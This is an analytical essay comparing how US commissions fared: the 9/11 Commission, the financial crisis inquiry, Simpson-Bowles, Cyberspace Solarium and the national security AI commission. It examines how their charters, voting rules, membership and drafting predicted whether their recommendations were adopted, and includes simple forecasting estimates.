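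Getting documents took longer. The commission issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three without litigation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*. The FAA had said it had already provided everything, but the commission learned from interviews that the FAA was still holding tapes and reports, according to CBS News' *9/11 Panel Subpoenas FAA*.

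The hardest dispute was over the president's daily intelligence briefs. In February 2004 the members voted down a proposal to subpoena the White House and accepted limited access, UPI (2004) reported. Four people read the briefs the commission had requested and wrote a 7,000-word report on them for the other members. The commission also received the full text of the 6 August 2001 brief on the threat from Al Qaeda. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, declined in February 2004 to testify in public but later did so.

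The commission said it saw every document it asked for, more than two million pages. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, agreed but added that the documents came "always after a lot of resistance and criticism", according to a KQ2 fact sheet. The commission's statement covers only documents the members knew to request. After news broke that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its interrogations of Al Qaeda operatives, Kean and Hamilton wrote in 2008 that the agency had never told them about the tapes, and called this "obstruction".

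These disputes took so much time that the commission asked for 60 more days. The White House resisted until victims' relatives and others pressured it, and then the Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Will Yield on 9/11 Panel Report* explains that Hastert gave way after noting that the commission would legally exist until 26 July anyway, because a clause gave it 60 days to close down. That date became the new deadline. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 108-207* (2004) extended the deadline from 18 months to 20 and shortened the closing period to 30 days.

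The budget and deadline in the charter were poor predictors of what the commission ended up with. The victims' families helped to change both, and Kean remembers them backing the commission whenever it needed more time or money.

### From the report to the law

The commission published its report on 22 July 2004, with no dissents. The members had disagreed on many points, but Gorton said that he and others decided against minority opinions, which would have weakened the report, out of respect for one another. When Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed a Democratic member, Jamie Gorelick, for failed counterterrorism policies, the Republican members defended her especially vigorously. Tama adds a more practical reason for the agreement. A member of Congress can win publicity by dissenting, while a commissioner has little to gain from it and knows that a unanimous report will carry more weight.

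The report became a national bestseller. It proposed a director of national intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies and a national counterterrorism centre to combine their work. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed these changes at first, and Tama credits strong public support with overcoming their opposition. Kean estimates that he and Hamilton testified to Congress at least 40 times, always with a member of the victims' families in the audience.

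Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created both bodies, and Bush signed it on 17 December 2004, 148 days after the report. Seventy-five representatives and two senators voted against the act, though Kean later remembered the votes in both houses as unanimous.

Kean had considered the election-season deadline one reason to expect the commission to fail. But the deadline may have helped, because politicians facing voters in November had good reason not to ignore a popular report on the attacks. If so, a forecaster reading the charter could have recognized that the deadline mattered and still misjudged its effect.

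The commission closed in August 2004, before Congress had acted. Its members then raised private money and continued as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project until 31 December 2005. The project testified to Congress and issued "report cards" grading how well the government was carrying out the recommendations, according to Indiana University's *A Guide to the Papers in the Modern Political Papers Collections*. Most of this work came after the 2004 act, so it probably did more to get the recommendations carried out than to get them adopted. Congress passed a second law on the commission's recommendations in 2007. The founding statute did not provide for such a campaign by the members.

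### The Joint Inquiry

The House and Senate intelligence committees had already investigated the attacks in their 2002 Joint Inquiry. Most of the figures below on that inquiry come from the Levin Center's *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Issues* (2022).

| | Joint Inquiry | 9/11 Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Serving members of Congress | Ten people outside government |
| Subject | The intelligence agencies | Nearly every part of government involved |
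| Budget | $2.6 million | $3 million, later about $15 million |
| Staff | 24 | Nearly 80 |
| Documents reviewed | Nearly 500,000 pages | More than 2 million pages |
| President's daily briefs | White House refused access | Limited access |
| Public text | Seven months after approval, with one section secret until 2016 | Immediate |

The congressional inquiry had to finish before a new Congress changed the committees' membership in January 2003. It started late, which left about six months to find facts and one month to write. The White House withheld the daily briefs and other papers, citing the separation of powers between Congress and the president. The 9/11 Commission's statute also placed it in the legislative branch, so legal status alone can't explain why it got further than the inquiry.

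Erik Dahl, a reviewer writing in Holsti and colleagues, says that the inquiry's report met "harsh dissents" and won little public support. "Dissents" is a little strong, because both committees approved the report unanimously and individual members then attached their own views. The disagreement was mostly about blame. Senator Richard Shelby, the Senate committee's vice chairman, complained in *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2002) that the inquiry had not named a single official whose decisions had left the country unprepared, but he supported giving the head of intelligence more power over budgets and management.

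The inquiry's first recommendation was a director of national intelligence with full budget and personnel powers (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2002). The 9/11 Commission, which examined the same attacks, made the same proposal 19 months later, and Congress acted only after that. This sequence is the best evidence that the commission caused the change.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the statute required the commission to build on the inquiry's findings, and several of the inquiry's staff joined the commission. By 2004 the agencies had also been wrong about Iraqi weapons, which strengthened the case for reform. The Levin Center credits both the inquiry and the commission for the 2004 act, including its provisions on intelligence careers in the FBI.

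Tama's definition excludes the inquiry, but if it were included, the result of his two-year test would depend on the start date. The committees approved their report on 10 December 2002 and formally filed it on 20 December. Bush signed the act on 17 December 2004, so the inquiry's main proposal would miss the two-year limit by a week if counted from approval, but meet it by three days if counted from filing.

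### How much the reforms changed

The Defense Department complained that a strong civilian intelligence chief might neglect support for military operations, and Congress created the new director's office without meaningful authority over budgets and personnel. Loch Johnson, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, thinks the complaint was implausible, since a president would fire any director who neglected troops in the field. Tama says even the weakened office has improved cooperation and information sharing. His measure counts the proposal as adopted, even though the Joint Inquiry had thought the powers Congress removed were necessary to make the agencies work as a whole.

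Zegart argues that the commission's reforms have not accomplished much. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, calls the commission's work flawed and politicised, and thinks it served largely to blame the intelligence agencies. Glenn Hastedt points out that the privacy board the commission proposed was virtually invisible for years.

Tama argues that commissions usually disband before implementation, and that persuading politicians to adopt proposals is remarkable enough for a body with only advisory power. Dahl agrees that most disband by then but suggests that the 9/11 Commission may be an exception, because its members kept campaigning. They spent more than a year grading the government on implementation, so it is fair to judge them partly by the results.

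Hamilton said in 2021 that the government had adopted almost all of the recommendations but had carried them out unevenly, particularly in the states. Kean said he had just been notified, 17 years after the report, that New Jersey would require a driving licence that was harder to forge. Both agreed that Congress had clearly failed to concentrate its oversight, as the commission had asked. Hamilton recalled that this oversight was spread over 10 or 12 committees, and Gorton had predicted that Congress would never concentrate it. The statute had listed congressional oversight among the commission's subjects from the start, and any serious proposal about it was likely to require the people voting on it to give up some of their own power.

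## Two economic commissions after the 2008 crash

Congress modeled the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, its inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, on the 9/11 Commission. Both had ten members and the power to issue subpoenas. They also look the same on Tama's three predictors, since both followed a crisis, came from Congress and had very broad mandates. But their results were very different. In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Politics of Governmental Investigations*, Perino (2012) found that the financial crisis inquiry had no discernible influence on the financial reform law of 2010.

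Nine months after the inquiry was founded, President Obama created the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform to propose ways to cut the federal deficit. It is usually called Simpson-Bowles, after its co-chairs, the former Republican senator Alan Simpson and Bill Clinton's former chief of staff Erskine Bowles. It had far less money than the inquiry and no subpoena power, but politicians used its work more.

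### The two charters

The inquiry's terms are in section 5 of the U.S. Congress's *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009*. The deficit panel's terms are in Obama's *Executive Order 13531* (2010) and in the charter that the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform filed two months later.

| | Financial crisis inquiry | Deficit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 20 May 2009, by statute | 18 February 2010, by executive order |
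| Task | Explain the causes of the crisis | Propose how to balance the budget, apart from interest payments, by 2015 |
| Members | 10, none of them serving officials | 18, including 12 sitting members of Congress |
| Appointments | Six by Democratic leaders, four by Republican leaders | Six by the president, three by each of four party leaders in Congress |
| Deadline | Report on 15 December 2010 | Vote by 1 December 2010 |
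| Votes needed for a report | Not stated | 14 of 18 |
| Information rights | Subpoenas; agencies must supply information | No subpoena power |
| Budget | "Such sums as are necessary" | $500,000 a year |
| Staff | No number given | Four full-time posts |

A reader could learn little from the open-ended budget clause. The inquiry started with $8 million and later sought another $1.8 million, but it ran short of time first, because it started slowly and its deadline was a fixed calendar date. It did not name its senior staff until December 2009, and by the end of March 2010, with 55% of the time before the deadline gone, it had spent only $1.4 million on salaries, according to the House Oversight Committee's *As Congress Prepares to Pass Additional Funding for FCIC*. That figure understates the work a little, because at least twelve of the staff were on loan from federal agencies.

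Congress also did not ask the inquiry for recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a Congressional Commission on the Financial Crisis* (2009) compared six earlier proposals and described all of them as calling for legislative recommendations, but the final statute required only findings and conclusions. The inquiry made no recommendations, so there is nothing to count in Tama's measure of adoption. A forecaster who read the reporting clause closely could have seen on the founding day that the commission lacked the usual route to influence.

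### Six appointees against four

Both chambers of Congress voted by wide margins, with no sign of trouble ahead. The Senate voted 92 to 4 to add a commission to the bill, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Panel Would Review Insurers* (2009), and the House passed the final version 338 to 52.

The appointment rule was a better warning. Most congressional commissions have either equal numbers from each party or one extra seat for the majority, but the inquiry gave the majority two extra. The statute set no voting rule for the report, and commissions without one usually decide by simple majority. Six members also made a quorum, so the six Democratic appointees could meet and adopt a report without any Republicans present. Republicans could block a subpoena, because issuing one required either the vice chairman's agreement or a majority that included at least one Republican appointee, but they could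 not block the report's conclusions.

In November 2010 the members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split by party over whether to miss the deadline. In another party-line vote, they limited each dissenter to nine pages in the report's commercial edition. The six Democratic appointees then approved the report and the four Republican appointees rejected it. Three of the Republicans wrote one dissent and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote another. The dissents fill 126 of the official edition's 662 pages, according to the Federal Depository Library Program's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

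The two main accounts were closer than one would expect from the vote. KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011) points out that both blamed exotic mortgages, failures by regulators and incompetent managers on Wall Street. Much of the dispute was over one sentence, in which the majority called the crisis avoidable.

Bill Thomas, the Republican vice chairman, blamed the split on the appointment rule, since any six votes were enough to send a report to Congress. Perino thinks this is only superficially right, because the majority still needed Republican support if it wanted people to take the report seriously. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a Republican member, told Congress that all ten members had seemed willing to look at the data for most of the inquiry, and that partisanship came late. His account is consistent with the rule playing a modest role. It let the majority stop bargaining and still publish once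 the members disagreed about the conclusions, but it did not prevent them from working together before then.

Equal numbers from each party might not have produced agreement either. Wallison had publicly blamed federal housing policy for the crisis since September 2008, before Congress created the inquiry, and in his dissent he blamed nothing else. The Congressional Research Service had warned that an even split can increase partisanship when the subject is partisan. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a unanimous report well below the usual two thirds, and lowered it further in July 2009, when party leaders named the members.

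### A report due after the law

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation after the crisis, in July 2010 (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2011). The inquiry's report was due five months later and came out on 27 January 2011. The delay hardly mattered, because even an on-time report would have come too late to shape the act.

Most of this was foreseeable. In April 2009 Senator Christopher Dodd supported an outside commission because, he argued, senators were too busy drafting financial reform to investigate the crisis as well. That meant the law and the inquiry would proceed at the same time. A week later the Congressional Research Service warned that a long deadline can deprive a commission of its main advantage, timely advice. Three of the rival bills would have required a report within a year of enactment and a fourth within 90 days. A one-year deadline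 counted from the inquiry's founding would have fallen in May 2010, two months before Congress passed Dodd-Frank. But the commission hired its senior staff in December 2009, so it would have had little to report by May.

*Financial crisis panel gets to work* (Scott, 2009) reported that the Obama administration hoped Congress would pass new regulations before the inquiry's findings were due. At the inquiry's first public meeting, on 17 September 2009, one member, Brooksley Born, urged Congress not to wait for the findings, because the urgency would fade as the economy recovered. Wallison argued that Congress should learn the causes of the crisis before legislating.

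Suppose that on the founding day a forecaster gave a 60% chance that Congress would pass its main reform before the report arrived. In that case the inquiry might have had a 5% chance of noticeably changing the law, through its hearings. If Congress had still not acted by December 2010, public anger would have cooled and an election would have intervened, so the chance that a reform influenced by the report would pass might have been 20%. Together:

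(0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.20) = 0.11

These inputs are guesses, but the forecast does not depend much on the first one. It stays between 6.5% and 15.5% for any chance of early passage from 30% to 90%. The forecast is low because the inquiry's prospects were poor whether or not Congress passed a law early. Perino supports this by arguing that Congress almost always passes major financial reforms just after a crisis. Republicans won the House in November 2010 and immediately tried to repeal Dodd-Frank, so waiting for the report would probably have meant no law at all.

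An investigation can influence a law even if its report comes out after the law passes. In the 1930s the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora ran a Senate inquiry into Wall Street, and its report also came after the main laws. But his hearings had already produced the evidence and public anger behind those laws. James Landis, who helped write the securities laws, said that "we built completely on his work". Dodd hoped the new inquiry would also pass evidence to Congress as it went along. The statute required the inquiry to consult the relevant committees but not to send them interim reports, which one rival bill would have required every month. Perino found no evidence that the exchange Dodd had in mind took place.

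A late report might also affect whether a law survives. Perino quotes an email in which Wallison urged the other Republican members not to put anything in their separate statements that would make it harder for the incoming House Republican majority to change or repeal Dodd-Frank. The email comes from the staff report that House Democrats wrote to defend the inquiry's majority, so the record is selective. Still, the email suggests that at least one member thought the inquiry's report could still matter.

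### Fourteen votes out of eighteen

The deficit panel's main obstacle was its voting rule, which required 14 of the 18 members to approve a final report. Democrats could hold at most ten seats, six filled by their leaders in Congress and four by the president, so at least four votes had to come from outside the party. Even if all six of the president's appointees agreed, eight of the 12 legislators had to join them. Five opponents could block a report, so the six legislators from either party could do it alone. Even 14 votes would have produced only a formal report, because the order did not require Congress to vote on it.

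The 14-vote requirement was demanding. If each member had independently had a 60% chance of supporting the package, the chance of a majority of at least ten would have been 74%, but the chance of reaching 14 would have been only 9%. For an even chance of 14 votes, each member would have needed to be about 75% likely to agree. Real members follow their parties and each other, so lopsided results in either direction are more common than this simple model implies. Still, a reader of the order could have seen that a package with solid majority support would probably fall short of 14 votes.

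In December 2010 the package won 11 votes to 7, three short of the 14 it needed. The president's appointees supported it five to one, while the sitting legislators split six to six.

The rule may have helped at the start. Republicans suspected that the White House wanted cover for tax increases, and some reports suggested that they might refuse to name any members. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Obama Establishes Deficit Commission* noted that their Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, agreed to make appointments on the day the commission was founded. A threshold that Democrats could not reach alone probably made that easier. But *Redesigning the Budget Process* (Butler and Higashi, 2018) cites the panel as an example of how such a threshold can weaken a commission's impact.

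Tama gives three reasons why the president and Congress did not adopt the package. The members were not unanimous, which he thinks was predictable because 12 of them were legislators under the same party pressures as their colleagues. There was no sense of crisis about the deficit. The proposals would have affected most Americans' standard of living, so they were bound to meet strong opposition.

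The 1981–83 commission on Social Security, the federal pension programme, helps to separate these reasons. It also dealt with taxes and benefits that mattered to millions of voters, and its members were not unanimous, approving a package by 12 to 3. That 80% majority would have met the deficit panel's 78% threshold. Congress passed a reform built around the package. The difference was that the programme's main fund was about to run out of money. This suggests that the missing crisis was the most important of Tama's three reasons, and it was also the easiest to see in February 2010.

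In March 2011, 64 senators signed a letter asking Obama to support measures along the lines of the deficit panel's proposals, and Obama's own deficit plan the following month drew heavily on them. Both are evidence that politicians found the panel's work useful, but neither counts as adoption, because the letter committed its signatories to very little and the president's plan still needed approval from Congress.

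### A judgement from December 2010

Charles Blahous, who had worked on President George W. Bush's 2001 commission on Social Security, compared the two bodies in *How to Run a Successful Commission (or Not)*, written in the month when both were due to finish. He wrote that the deficit panel had "surpassed all reasonable expectations" while the inquiry was "essentially disintegrating". He expected people to dismiss the inquiry's report as partisan, but he expected the deficit panel's proposals to influence fiscal decisions for months or years.

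He was right about the inquiry. When the report came out, members of Congress used the three competing accounts as a reason to discount it. Robert Litan, who co-directed a separate study of the crisis, predicted in the Los Angeles Times article *Panel produces fractured view of financial crisis* that the reports would "likely just collect dust".

His view of the deficit panel is harder to judge. Blahous defined success as having recommendations reflected to a significant extent in later legislation. The panel mostly failed by that test. In March 2012 the House voted 382 to 38 against a budget modelled on its plan. Congress had capped some spending in August 2011, roughly as he had expected, but in a deal over the federal debt limit, so the panel's share of the credit is unclear. The senators' letter and Obama's plan support his weaker claim that the proposals would stay in use. Blahous also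 wrote that if elected officials ignored the proposals, this would be their choice and not a failure of the commission, so almost no outcome could have proved him wrong.

He attributed the difference between the two bodies to leadership. Simpson and Bowles consulted their members patiently and kept their confidences, while the inquiry's majority, in his view, set out to validate a partisan account. Better leaders might well have produced a more widely accepted report, as Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton did on the 9/11 Commission. But the report was not due until December 2010, so even better leaders could not have used it to influence a law that Congress passed that July.

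Blahous and Tama also disagree about the 12 sitting legislators. Blahous called the mix of members nearly ideal because Congress could not wholly ignore a panel that included its own members, while Tama would have preferred respected former members. The legislators split six to six, which supports Tama's view as far as reaching agreement is concerned, but does not show whether a panel of former members would have attracted 64 senators.

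### Subpoenas without influence

The inquiry had some of the strongest formal powers that Congress gives a commission. It could compel testimony and documents, and courts could punish anyone who refused. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses, according to the survey that Wright introduced.

Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, at first preferred to ask firms to cooperate voluntarily. He had little alternative, because subpoenas required Republican consent, a condition the House had added to the Senate's version of the bill. The commission issued its first subpoena in April 2010, 11 months after its founding, to the credit rating agency Moody's. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had stalled since January and then sent five terabytes of files without an index. After receiving a subpoena in June, it quickly scheduled interviews it had long delayed. By August,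 Angelides was complaining about the bank again, and the Dodd-Frank financial reform act was already law.

Perino argues that the inquiry should have issued subpoenas routinely from the start, because financial firms receive them often. The 9/11 Commission had more reason for restraint, since the White House could have delayed it in court. Perino's advice on how to investigate is convincing, but faster access to Goldman's files would not have changed the report's due date or given the inquiry any recommendations to make.

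The 9/11 Commission had almost the same subpoena power as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission but far more influence, so subpoena power cannot explain the difference. The deficit panel had no subpoena power, but it had little need for it because it worked mainly with public budget figures. Subpoenas help a commission establish facts that someone is unwilling to reveal. They add to its influence only if politicians need those facts to act and have not yet decided when the facts arrive. If either condition is missing, a forecaster should give subpoena power a likelihood ratio close to 1, which leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

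## The cyberspace and AI commissions created in 2018

The U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), approved on 13 August 2018, created two commissions on new technology. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had to find a strategy for defending the United States against major cyberattacks. It took its name from an exercise that President Eisenhower started in 1953, in which groups argued for different strategies against the Soviet Union. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, called the AI commission here, had to advise on developing AI for defence and national security.

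The same Congress and president created both commissions on the same day, so the political climate at the founding can't explain a difference in their results. Tama's three predictors can't either, because they were the same for both commissions. Neither followed a crisis, Congress created both, and both had broad mandates, so a forecaster would have expected little from either. The AI commission's mandate had ten headings, from research spending to the law of armed conflict, and the last covered anything else it considered relevant to national defence. *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that the act's definition of AI seemed meant to include artificial general intelligence as well as narrow systems.

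### The two charters

Solarium's terms below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020). The AI commission's terms come from C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) and from HSToday.

| | Solarium | AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14: four legislators, four executive officials, six outsiders | 15 |
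| Who chose them | Congressional leaders chose the outsiders; agencies sent the officials | Congress chose 12, the Defense Department two, the Commerce Department one |
| Money | $4 million | $10 million |
| Staff | The intelligence director and the Defense Department had to supply staff and support free of charge | Not compared |
| Reports | A strategy, with the policies and laws needed to carry it out | A first report by February 2019, then annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020 |
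| Final report published | 11 March 2020 | March 2021 |

The funding gap between the two commissions is smaller than it looks, because Solarium did not have to pay for the staff it borrowed. Those staff and the four officials on the commission also connected it to people who handled classified material every day. Neither commission was investigating anyone's failures, so the power to compel evidence mattered less than it had for the 9/11 Commission. The FDD memo on Solarium does not include legal power to demand documents among its 12 conditions for a successful commission.

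The AI commission's timetable was unrealistic from the start. According to Inside Defense, the deadline for appointing its members was 13 November 2018, which left about three months to hire staff, meet and write the first report. The commission's own papers, which it released under a freedom of information request (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2020), give May 2019 as that report's due date instead. They give October 2020 as the date for both the final report and the end of the commission, but the commission delivered the report five months late and disbanded in the autumn of 2021.

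Solarium started slowly too. In May 2019, nine months after the law passed, its co-chair Senator Angus King said the group was still deciding how to organise itself and allocate its resources, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Debating the future of cyber* (2019). That summer the Senate proposed that the commission report in February 2020 and the House proposed September 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *Suzanne Spaulding Cyberspace Solarium Commission to Publish Security Recommendations Early Next Year*. Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director, later said that many commissions take 12 to 18 months to do work that should be done in the first two.

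### Legislators and officials as members

Solarium's legislators were well placed to get its proposals into the annual defence act, which Congress reliably passes. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the act. King, an independent from Maine, sat on the Senate committee, and another member, the Democratic representative Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee of the House committee. Montgomery had been the Senate committee's policy director, according to the chair of a U.S. Senate hearing on the report.

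Tama argues against appointing serving politicians because they bring their parties' interests with them, and the deficit panel's 12 legislators did split evenly. Solarium had only four legislators, one from each party in each chamber, and the parties had no settled positions on cybersecurity to defend. Staff told FDD that the four were known as moderates and that the co-chairs came to every meeting. This suggests that serving legislators help on subjects that have not yet divided the parties and are a risk on subjects that have, though two commissions are thin evidence for a rule.

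A reader of the 2018 act could see the four seats for legislators but not who would fill them. Langevin, a Democrat, could also chair a House subcommittee only after his party won the House in November 2018, three months after the founding.

The seats for executive officials were more unusual. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official who served on Solarium, said commissions normally work in secret and then hand over a finished report. Agencies take months to study it, and by then the administration is often nearly over. Solarium's four executive officials heard the proposals while the commission was still writing them. One adviser thought the officials took part seriously because Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked.

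This closeness may have made the proposals easier to adopt partly by making them milder. Samantha Ravich, another member, said that when the commission could not agree on something, it weighed whether including it was worth having minority views in the report. A staff director said the commission wrote every recommendation with political compromise in mind. A high adoption rate therefore partly reflects a commission's choice to leave out contentious proposals.

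The Cyberspace Solarium Commission did ask for some difficult changes, including a single committee on cybersecurity in each chamber of Congress. By 2025 Congress had shown no interest in that proposal. The 9/11 Commission's proposal to concentrate congressional oversight had met the same resistance.

### Recommendations already written as bills

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Four months later its staff released *Legislative Proposals* (2020), which turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft bills. A legislator who liked an idea could copy the text instead of asking a lawyer to write it. Nine months after the report, Congress passed the defence act for 2021, which contained 22 provisions from the commission.

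FDD calls the drafting one of the main reasons for this success. That is plausible, but the ten interviewees listed in the memo had all worked for the commission or its members, and people tend to credit their own work. Nobody has compared the outcomes of the 54 drafted proposals with those of the other 28. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because staff drafted bills for the proposals that needed legislation.

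The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also drafted bills. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) included an appendix of legislative language and a table of the funding required. A later report by the commission included both as well. Drafting therefore can't account for a difference between the two commissions, although it might help explain why both did better than a forecaster would have expected.

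Luck helped Solarium in 2020. It launched its report on the day the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, and the report seemed likely to be ignored. But the pandemic also disrupted lobbying, while congressional staff still had to fill the defence bill, the NDAA. Montgomery recalled that "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff". Solarium's drafts were useful partly because others with proposals had trouble reaching Congress that year.

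A reader could have partly predicted the drafting from the charter, because Congress had asked Solarium which policies and legislation its strategy would require. The financial crisis inquiry's charter required only findings. But many commissions that are asked for legislative recommendations respond with a paragraph of general advice, so the 250 pages were due more to the staff than to the charter.

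### What the 58 percent measures

In its 2021 act Congress also told Solarium to review how the government was carrying out the commission's recommendations and to report every year, a duty that was not in the 2018 charter. CSC 2.0, a successor project based at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, now does this work. The table converts the percentages in its newest assessment, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), into numbers of recommendations out of the original 82.

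| Year of assessment | Implemented | Nearing or partial | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 35% |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 58.5% |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 68% |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 79% |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 70% |

The widely quoted 58% combines both categories as of 2022, two years after the report. Ma counts a recommendation as "implemented" once a law, an executive order or some other definitive action includes it, which is closer to adoption than to implementation in the sense used here. The second category is looser still, because it includes both proposals that the government has partly adopted and proposals in a bill that only has a clear path to approval. By 2022, the government had therefore at least partly adopted between 25 and 48 of the 82 recommendations, or between 30% and 59%.

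The FDD memo compares the 58% with its 31% for commissions without a crisis. As the memo words it, the 31% covers only full adoption, while the 58% includes partial and expected adoption. Solarium's figure for full adoption in 2022 was:

25 / 82 = 30.5%

On that comparison Solarium did no better than average, but the comparison is also unfair, because its 82 recommendations include many minor proposals and Tama looked only at the main ones. Solarium's 30% on a long list is probably a better result than 31% on a short one. Zegart's 10% also comes from full lists of recommendations, but her test was harder than Ma's.

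Solarium probably outperformed the typical agenda commission, but nobody has measured by how much. To do so, someone would have to select the report's main proposals without knowing which were adopted, then count how many the government had at least partly adopted by March 2022. The results might still be mixed, because Congress created the national cyber director, a White House post that was one of the commission's best-known proposals, but not the proposed cybersecurity committees.

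The people assessing the commission also have a stake in the results. King and Montgomery both put their names to Ma's 2025 assessment, and the foundation that houses the project published the memo praising the commission. Some of the summaries overstate how much was implemented. The memo states that three quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented", but in the same month Ma put full implementation at 35%. Ma also writes that more than three quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the accompanying chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearly implemented, which is 68% of the total.

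These slips are easy to find only because the project publishes its categories and counts. A forecaster can use the series if the question specifies the category and the edition. For example, "Will the government have implemented at least 40% of the 82 recommendations?" resolves as no under the 2022 edition, yes under 2023 and 2024, and no under 2025.

### The reversal of 2025

The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29, the first large reversal since the assessments began. The Trump administration had been shrinking the federal workforce and closing offices since February 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) presented the assessment as a measure of the effects of those changes.

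One example is the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined intelligence on hacking and briefed the companies that run critical infrastructure. Solarium recommended that Congress write the centre into law and strengthen it. The Biden administration re-established it in fiscal year 2022, but in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced its closure. The Trump administration also abolished a council through which companies and agencies shared information, and reorganised the State Department's cyber diplomats.

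The biggest loss may have been at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian defender of federal networks, which Solarium had wanted to strengthen. The White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third. The House Appropriations Committee preferred a budget cut of 5%.

If "implemented" meant only that a law or order existed, staff cuts could not lower the count. The assessors evidently consider whether a reform still works, so the count rises when reforms are adopted and falls when something closer to implementation weakens. The assessment is also advocacy. It opens with five requests to the president and Congress, including more money and staff for CISA, and a discouraging count supports those requests. But the closures and cuts are on the public record, and the direction of the change doesn't depend on the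 assessors' judgement.

The 2025 edition is the latest annual assessment the project lists, so the evidence for 2026 comes from news reports. In June CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people after a year of layoffs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). By September about 1,000 workers had left the agency, and three senior House Democrats had introduced a bill requiring it to assess what its remaining workforce could do (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). In October the agency published a year-long schedule for reviewing its services while it rebuilt. In November it still had no permanent leader.

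The national cyber director's office has survived three administrations, but its director has changed often. Sean Cairncross, the third director, left in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). The post is a clear case of adoption, since Congress created it and it still exists. It is more doubtful that the post does what Solarium intended. Ma's assessment found that the director could review agencies' cyber budgets but had no authority to make them fit together.

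These reports suggest that CISA has begun to rebuild but has not recovered what it lost in 2025. A new assessment might move a few recommendations up or down, but nothing in the news suggests a return to the 2024 peak.

### The AI commission's uncertain record

The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was as broad as its mandate. A draft had 16 chapters, on subjects from autonomous weapons and spying to patents and computer chips. The commission wanted the government to train and hire more people with AI skills, work with allies, and use AI routinely in military operations and intelligence. It supported developing fully autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorised their use. After submitting the report, it spent six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to get its proposals adopted, especially in the next defence act,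 according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

It is hard to say how many of the AI commission's recommendations were adopted. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, an autumn 2021 news item summarising a Wired article, reports that they appeared in "over 190 laws this year alone". That can't be literally true, because the defence act signed on 27 December 2021 was only the 81st public law of a Congress that had begun in January. The figure may refer to bills or to separate provisions within laws, but neither would show what share of the recommendations was adopted. Comparing it with Solarium's 48 therefore doesn't show that the AI commission had four times the influence.

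It is also hard to tell which of the AI commission's proposals later governments dropped, because it has no year-by-year record like Solarium's. The staffing cuts and closures of 2025 may have undone some of them, but any figure would be a guess. Forecasters need such a record too, because they can't settle a question about a commission's influence unless someone collects the answer. Congress could have written that duty into both charters in 2018, but it didn't give the duty to Solarium until two years later, after the commission had become popular with the committees that wrote the law.

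The membership of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence raises a question about whose interests it served. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. Its December 2018 biographies also list Safra Catz, co-chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, head of Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google's cloud division. All four companies sell computing services that a government would need if it bought more AI. The commission's first quarterly recommendations in 2020 called for more spending on AI research and faster use of AI in the Defense Department.

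The conflict of interest is plain, though it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. The government lagged the companies in AI and needed people who understood the technology. Other members came from universities, research institutes and earlier government posts, and the report had a chapter on privacy and civil liberties. Still, executives with products to sell are less independent than retired officials, and Tama values independence in commissioners. A better test would be whether the commission pressed as hard for recommendations that would have cost its members' employers money as it did for the spending.

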